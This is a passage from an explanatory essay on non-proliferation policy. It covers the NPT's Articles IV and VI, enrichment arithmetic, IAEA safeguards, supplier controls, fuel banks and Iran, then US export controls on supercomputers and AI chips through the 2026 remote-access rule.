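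In return, the non-nuclear states got Articles IV and VI. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the first paragraph of Article IV protects a country's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that the country keeps to Article II and to Article I, which forbids the nuclear-weapon states to pass weapons on. The second paragraph covers sharing between countries. Members undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

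Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to bargain over how well the nuclear states had kept their commitments.

### Why one plant can serve a reactor or a bomb

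About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238.

Operators usually enrich uranium in a gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, and operators draw off the enriched gas near the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so they connect hundreds of them in a cascade. To go from reactor fuel to bomb material, they pass the gas through more stages of the same machines.

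Most of the enrichment work is done in the early stages. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, and only the last column accounts for the uranium-235 lost in the waste.

| Enrichment | Uranium-235 atoms | Uranium-238 atoms left | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 7 | 993 | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 7 | 133 | 78% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 7 | 28 | 92% |
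| 60% | 7 | 5 | 98% |
| 90% (bomb material) | 7 | 1 | 100% |

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. They assign uranium with a fraction x of uranium-235 a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the natural uranium used. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of 90% uranium for a bomb takes 193 units, and a kilogram of 5% uranium for a reactor takes 7.2. Each kilogram of bomb material requires about 21 kg of the reactor fuel as an intermediate step, which takes 150 of the 193 units to make.

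A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 144,000 separative work units to enrich. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and producing that takes about 5,400 units. A plant that can supply a single reactor could therefore make material for some 27 bombs a year, or one every two weeks. Starting from reactor fuel it had already made, it would need about three days per bomb. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, but they explain why suppliers worry about a plant even when inspectors have never found any misuse there.

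Plutonium creates a similar problem after fuel is used. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for use in new fuel or in a bomb. Countries can share reactors more safely than enrichment or reprocessing plants, because a country that only buys fuel and stores the used fuel has no separated bomb material.

### What inspectors can do

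A government under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They also check the books to see that the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, equals the closing stock. The IAEA reports discrepancies to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

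The agency normally aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. An enrichment plant might produce that much in days, so inspectors visit these plants more often. Even prompt detection only gives other governments time to respond. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

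Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member under safeguards, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran have not.

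The treaty members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, insist that such voluntary steps must not become legal obligations. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the 2026 treaty review, also calls on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards, which the treaty does not require of them.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

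In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that used heavy water from the United States and that Canada had supplied in the 1950s on India's promise of peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and since it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had broken no treaty obligation. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

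Some suppliers were already meeting as the Zangger Committee to decide which goods needed safeguards under Article III. The committee still describes that export clause as vital to keeping nuclear material and equipment in peaceful use (Zangger Committee, 2026). After the test, seven suppliers (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London in 1975. France had not yet joined the treaty, and no country took part as a buyer. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines in 1978 asking members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

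At the time, France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had agreed to help Brazil with both enrichment and reprocessing. Under American pressure, the South Korean deal collapsed in 1976 and France backed out of the Pakistani one in 1978. Brazil received an enrichment method that never became commercially useful, and its navy later developed centrifuges.

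In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply nuclear goods only to states without nuclear weapons that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They also began to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 2011 they adopted criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its safeguards, and have either the Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent in force.

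In 2004, US President George W. Bush had proposed a stricter rule, under which suppliers would refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Like the frequency register, the rule would have protected early users, but latecomers could not have worked around them. The other suppliers did not adopt it.

### Did suppliers rewrite Article IV?

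The non-aligned countries argue that these controls changed the bargain after they had signed it. In their 2025 paper, they say that Article III already provides the assurance suppliers need, so suppliers should not restrict transfers to any country with full safeguards. They also quote Article III's requirement that safeguards avoid hampering members' economic or technological development.

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) claims a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. The Movement also objects to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown to 48 governments, including Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, so its members are no longer only rich exporters. Most developing countries are still not members.

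The United States reads Article IV differently. According to New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, American officials held that suppliers should withhold help if they believe it would encourage proliferation, even when the buyer says its purpose is peaceful. On this reading, a country that seeks weapons loses the protection of Article IV, and suppliers may withhold help without proof that it is doing so.

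Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, points out that Article IV neither mentions a right to enrich uranium nor prohibits enrichment. Iran reads the right in Article IV as covering every step of fuel production and cites the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences. Members adopted those documents by consensus, which strengthens Iran's case.

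A country that builds its own centrifuges under safeguards has a good claim under the first paragraph of Article IV. A country that wants to buy centrifuges has to rely on the second, whose phrase "fullest possible exchange" leaves suppliers some discretion. Suppliers weaken their case for refusing when they treat similar buyers differently, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. Suppliers can reply that safeguards detect misuse but cannot undo it, and that North Korea kept its plants when it left the treaty.

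### The exception for India

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule, at the urging of the United States. India had tested weapons again in 1998 and remained outside the treaty. In return for the exemption it agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and keep its moratorium on testing.

Supporters of the exemption argued that more of India's reactors would come under inspection and that India had not spread weapons technology to others. But the treaty's non-nuclear members had given up weapons in return for access, and India now had access while keeping its weapons. The non-aligned countries ask for unrestricted trade with members under full safeguards and none with outsiders who refuse them, and the exemption reversed that priority. In their 2026 statement, they demand a "total and complete prohibition"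 on nuclear transfers to such outsiders. The demand names no country and would also apply to Israel. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but not to the group of treaty members that wrote the statement.

India gained more from imported fuel than from foreign reactors. Imported uranium helped raise output at existing reactors from about half of capacity to about four-fifths within a few years. Few new foreign reactors followed, largely because India's 2010 liability law exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

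### Fuel in place of the technology

If a country could always count on buying fuel, it would have little commercial reason to enrich uranium itself. The idea of a shared fuel stock is older than the treaty. The Arms Control Association (2015) traces it to US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, which proposed that governments contribute uranium to an international bank.

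Buyers had reason to distrust ordinary supply contracts. The United States had promised decades of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, then stopped after a 1978 American law made full safeguards a condition of export. France took over the supply in 1982. Iran lent about $1 billion to a French-led enrichment project in the 1970s and took a stake in it, but received no enriched uranium from the project after the 1979 revolution.

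The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980 to agree on principles for nuclear supply. Buyers wanted long-term contracts whose conditions could not change, while suppliers wanted to keep the right to add conditions against proliferation. The committee stopped work in 1987 without an agreement.

The idea returned in the 2000s, partly because of Iran, and led to the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. NS Energy reports that voluntary contributions of $150 million paid for it, including money from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. It contains about 61 tonnes of uranium, about three years' supply for one large reactor and less than 1% of what the world's reactors use in a year.

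According to the IAEA, a country can ask the agency's fuel bank for uranium only if an exceptional disruption has cut the supply to a nuclear power plant and the country cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* adds that the buyer must have a full safeguards agreement in force and be in good standing under the treaty. The buyer also pays for the uranium and has to find a company to make it into fuel rods, which the bank does not cover.

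The bank opened on 10 December 2019. Nobody has requested any of its uranium since, according to the host plant, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. NucNet lists two other guarantees, a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia and a British promise of enrichment services.

An unused reserve is not necessarily a failure, because it is meant for emergencies and commercial suppliers have been reliable enough that few countries need a last resort. But the guarantee is weakest for the countries that most fear a political cut-off. A government in a dispute over its safeguards is probably not in good standing, so it could lose access to the bank at the same time as it loses its ordinary suppliers.

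Unlike some earlier proposals, the bank does not require users to give up enrichment. This made it easier for developing countries to accept but less of a substitute for enrichment technology. The non-aligned countries remain wary, and they said in a 2026 statement that any decision on shared approaches to the fuel cycle needs consensus.

### Who acquired weapons and who got nuclear power

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Not counting Israel, which probably had weapons before the treaty opened for signature, four countries have built their first since then, and only North Korea had joined the treaty before doing so.

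In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, US President John F. Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the controls around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. NTI has worked on these institutions for decades and may favor them, but fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than were forecast.

It is harder to say how much of that gap the supplier controls explain. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for defence, and American pressure helped stop their weapons programmes. Sweden and Switzerland explored nuclear weapons and gave them up for their own reasons. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea were all determined enough to get a bomb.

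Pakistan's experience suggests that the controls mostly delayed such countries. After France withdrew from the reprocessing deal, Pakistan relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and bought parts through front companies. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never got its programme working and gave it up in 2003, and Iran needed well over a decade to go from its first purchases to a working pilot plant. Controls that delay a country by ten or fifteen years can be enough to stop a programme if the government changes its mind in the meantime.

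Supplier controls explain much less about who has nuclear power than cost and infrastructure do. Suppliers rarely refused to sell ordinary reactors to Non-Proliferation Treaty members in good standing. But a large reactor costs billions of dollars and needs a strong grid and trained staff, which rules it out for most poor countries. About thirty countries run power reactors, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

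South Korea lost its reprocessing deal but still built more than twenty reactors. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Iran insisted on enrichment and has one power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel. For electricity, at least, the two latecomers that accepted enrichment as a service from abroad did better than the one that insisted on having the technology.

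Joining the treaty did not guarantee a country more reactors, though. India has over twenty and Pakistan has six, and neither is a member. Among the treaty's developing-country members, only China has as many as six, and Article IV contributed little to China's reactors.

### Iran and the 2026 review

Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it had not declared to the IAEA. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, which Pandey describes as a protest and a negotiating tactic.

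Pandey cites a 2025 IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level. By the arithmetic above, about 42 kg would yield one bomb's worth of 90% uranium, so the stock is enough for roughly ten bombs, and Iran had already done 98% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, shortly after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran had just declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April.

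The treaty's members began their four-week review in New York less than three weeks later. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the reviews of 2015 and 2022 had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural text on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

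Delegates therefore left the meaning of Article IV unchanged. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three failures to regional disputes and argues that reviews should not focus on them. That is fair for 2015 and 2022, when the obstacles were a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East and a Russian-occupied power plant in Ukraine. The dispute over Iran is harder to set aside as regional, because the non-aligned countries share Iran's argument about enrichment.

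The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question and sanctions. They missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Negotiators considered Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, as a custodian for Iran's uranium stockpile, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*.

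In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps the uranium, and it asked for access to count the uranium. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment, but it also left inspectors unable to say where the uranium is.

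### What the controls cost

Critics of the regime mostly accept that it slowed the spread of weapons, but they object that it restrains only the states without them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal. Meanwhile, pressure against proliferation falls on Iran, North Korea and a few countries that might one day want weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made much the same point to the review's participants, calling it "simply wrong" for nuclear-weapon states to expect others to keep their obligations regardless (IPS, 2026).

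Despite this complaint, North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and non-nuclear states have largely kept their promise not to build weapons. The complaint has had more effect on members' willingness to accept new measures. Brazil and Egypt have not accepted the Additional Protocol, many developing countries distrust schemes for shared fuel, and suppliers had to write their export rules among themselves because the full membership would not have agreed to them.

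Iran may test this further. Some of its legislators have introduced a bill to leave the treaty, Pandey notes, but its foreign ministry says Iran will honour its obligations as long as it is a member (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). Pandey argues that attacking a treaty member during negotiations sets a dangerous precedent and may push a country towards the bomb. Defenders of the strikes can answer that Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which its only power reactor could not use. Other governments will have to decide which lesson to draw, and the treaty's next review is not until 2031.

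## Export controls on computing power, from supercomputers to AI chips

Weapons designers use computers to simulate nuclear explosions, so governments that restricted nuclear technology restricted fast computers too. In the mid-1980s India asked the United States for a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on AI chips and global justice, the Reagan administration argued over the request for years. The Pentagon opposed the sale because of India's nuclear programme and its close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered model, the one-processor X-MP/14, instead of the two-processor X-MP/24 India had wanted. Two years later the next administration had to decide whether to allow supercomputer sales to Brazil and Israel.

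India responded by setting up a state research centre, C-DAC, in 1988 to build its own machine. C-DAC released the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so they linked up to 256 cheap ones from the British company Inmos. The largest version had a theoretical peak of about a billion calculations a second, roughly four times the Cray's. It was slower in practice because programmers had to split each task among the processors, and many tasks were hard to divide. India still had to import the chips, but they were ordinary commercial parts that nobody thought worth withholding.

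### Why the limits of the 1990s kept rising

In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports and measured computers' performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies could buy almost anything. Most of Latin America and South-East Asia needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. In the third tier, which included India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the Middle East, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few others could buy practically nothing.

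The government then raised the civilian limit for the third tier five times in just over six years, to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 16 months.

Officials had little choice but to raise the limit, because it was a fixed number and ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks guarded its new desktop computer, which it said the government had classed as a weapon. If the limit had stayed at its 1995 level, exporters would soon have needed a licence to sell office equipment that a buyer in Delhi could get from many other sellers. Buyers could also link many permitted machines into a fast one, as C-DAC had done, so the speed of a single machine became a poorer measure of what a country could compute. Raising the limit therefore gave up little control, but each increase came only after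 exporters had complained for months.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first AI chip controls to 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment used to make the chips, and they applied to China and to listed companies. The bureau said it wanted to slow China's work on weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance.

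The rules now measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Chips do fewer operations per second on longer numbers, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could get a lower score by quoting the chip's speed on those.

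The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with the same arithmetic speed and slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test targets buyers who would link many small chips, as C-DAC did.

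Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower class of controls. The Cairo Review cites the H20 as evidence that exporters get around such rules. It is also evidence that the rules worked to some extent, since Chinese customers got a chip with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, although it had plenty of fast memory and ran trained models well.

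The 2023 rules also extended the controls to more countries, including all those under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they bought the chips. The embargoed group has included the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Somalia as well as China and Russia. Controls designed for China's army therefore also apply to a university in Kinshasa that wants a few H100 chips.

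### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. The bureau said it chose places whose governments had measures against diversion (the passing of chips to forbidden buyers) and whose companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. The group included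 only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland and Portugal among others. It also excluded Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

At the other end, the bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and the countries under arms embargo. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, were in the middle group, and each had a quota.

The national quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790,000,000 TPP in total, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The bureau would normally approve applications until a country reached its quota and then refuse the rest. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its quota doubled. Outside the quota, any buyer could receive a smaller amount each year without a licence, and a data-centre company could apply to become a "validated end user" with a much larger allowance of its own.

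| Limit under the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National quota, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National quota, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027 one validated company could therefore have had more than six times the quota of the country it operated in, and a country could host several such companies. To qualify, a company had to accept security conditions and disclose any ties to the armed forces of embargoed countries. The number of chips a middle-group country could get depended mostly on whether its data-centre companies could pass an American review.

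Companies from the favoured countries needed only one approval to build data centres almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in favoured countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put the equivalent of 70,000 in Brazil, more than Brazil's whole national quota.

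### What the quota would have meant

The quota set a maximum for each country but reserved no chips for it, so a government with no money got nothing from its allowance. The allowance was the same size for every country under the quota, like the 800 MHz that each country received in the 1988 orbital plan. The 50,000 chips came to one for every 28,000 people in India and five for each person in Tuvalu.

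Filling the quota would have cost $1.7 billion at the 2022 price of $34,000 a chip, not counting buildings and electricity. That is more than India's whole public AI budget, so for most poor countries money was a tighter limit than the quota. The quota mattered more to places with capital or foreign investors, such as the Gulf states, Malaysia and Poland.

The bureau guarded against paper claims by requiring a purchase order for real goods with each application and normally limiting licences to one year. The ITU took decades to adopt weaker requirements for satellites.

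The bureau based the figures on an estimate of the cluster, or group of linked chips, needed to train the largest AI models. It set the validated companies' allowances about twelve months behind that size, and said the national quota would let countries develop any model short of the frontier. By a rough calculation, the quota's 50,000 chips, linked in one place and running at the 40% of top speed typical of large training runs, would do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That is the amount of training at which the same rule began to treat a model as dangerous enough to control. A country would have had to give its entire quota to one project, but the quota was not far below the frontier in early 2025.

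If new computing capacity doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, it would be sixteen times larger after three years, but the quota for those three years was fixed. Officials in the 1990s had to keep raising their limits to avoid requiring export licences for desktop computers. Their successors would have had to raise the quota just to keep latecomers the same distance behind.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, unless the developer had published them. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for export outside the favoured countries, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model permanently. The bureau stated that it was adding no restrictions on using a model over the internet, so the Cairo Review overstates the rule when it describes this as a ban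 on making frontier models available to users in certain countries.

### Protests and private bargains

Some of the loudest objections came from American allies subject to a quota. The European Commission complained on the day of the announcement that the rule treated some EU members differently from others, and Poland's government objected to being left out of the favoured group. Nvidia argued that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Poorer countries had as much reason to object to the principle, but few had orders that the quota would have blocked.

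Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the announcement came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies.

President Trump was in the Gulf that week, and agreements with individual governments replaced the quota. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a plan for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports gave a preliminary figure of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country. G42's yearly share alone would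 have been twice the Diffusion Rule's quota for three years, and more than twice in computing power because the chips were newer.

Deliveries lagged far behind. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for Humain and G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. In return for its deal, the Emirates had promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

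A rich country with cheap energy could do much better by bargaining than under the quota, but a country with nothing to invest could not. The poorer country also lost the one thing the quota had offered, a published figure up to which it could expect approval. The Diffusion Rule gave latecomers equal amounts on paper, somewhat as the ITU's 1988 plan did, while the deals were more like the way nuclear suppliers choose their customers.

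Policy towards China also loosened for a time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed licences for some advanced chips, including the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. It limited shipments to half of a chip's US sales and required checks on remote access. In June the bureau applied the same export-control powers to AI models.

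### Renting the chips instead of importing them

Chinese companies could always avoid needing a licence for chips by renting time on them in another country and receiving only the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains why this was legal. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

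A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits remote access to American computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to reach this computing power from countries to which the chips cannot be exported. The government's case is therefore that renting out a chip should be treated consistently with shipping it. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

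The first part covers data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under arms embargo. That limit is roughly 760 H100s (15,800 TPP each) or 330 of the newer B200s (about 36,000 TPP each).

At the same 40% of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can still use a cluster of that size to run models for customers or train small ones, but it could not train a frontier model in a useful time.

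According to Morrison Foerster, the rule closes some obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a large customer's work across several buildings. The limit also applies to chips that an operator bought for other customers and later rents to a Chinese one. Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

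One exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the bureau receives the required monthly reports. The bureau also lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the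 export-control system.

A less noticed provision affects chip design. A factory that makes an advanced chip for an outside designer must presume that the chip is controlled unless it can show otherwise. The new rule leaves designers in countries that face the licence requirement, now including these five, fewer ways to overcome that presumption. India was able to get around the Cray restrictions by designing its own computer with imported British processors. But a Brazilian or Malaysian company that designs its own AI chip today would probably need TSMC to make it, and TSMC falls under the American rules because it uses American technology.

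The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced. Governments and companies can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

### Smuggling, and what the controls did to China

Epoch AI inferred large-scale smuggling into China from customs records. The November rule followed a more specific allegation. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. At $34,000 a chip, that would be about 220,000 chips, or fewer if the sum includes servers and networking equipment. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

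Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found unused server racks with the chips missing. This suggests that the chips were never installed at the site. The raid did not show where they went, and one case is weak evidence about the total.

The evidence on China's AI industry is mixed. China has a tenth of the world's compute, well below its share of the world economy. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that the Cairo Review describes as matching earlier OpenAI models. Some commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed.

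DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rule and that the 2023 rule then banned. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls was too loose, but weak evidence about the later versions. Together, 2,048 H800s have a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times what a data centre abroad can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem.

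The controls also gave China a reason to develop its own chips, and the Cairo Review warns that China could eventually overtake the United States as a result. China had been subsidising chip production for years before 2022, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy. Chinese chip designers now have a large home market with weaker foreign competition, but they still lack the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which the controls also cover.

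### How the five countries responded

The South-East Asian governments mostly promised to cooperate. Singapore is rich but is subject to the same licence requirement as its middle-income neighbours. It called itself a trusted hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry.

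Malaysia has more to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and analysts warn that tighter scrutiny could slow the sector's growth. Malaysia was put on the list even though it had introduced its own permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025. Three days before the US published its rule, Malaysia's trade ministry had also said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, and whether legally.

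These governments would have gained little by protesting publicly. They depend on American chips, they could be penalised under the rule for tolerating evasion, and part of the investment at risk comes from American companies that the exemption protects. Some data centres in their countries also earned money from Chinese customers, so operators who had broken no law will bear part of the cost.

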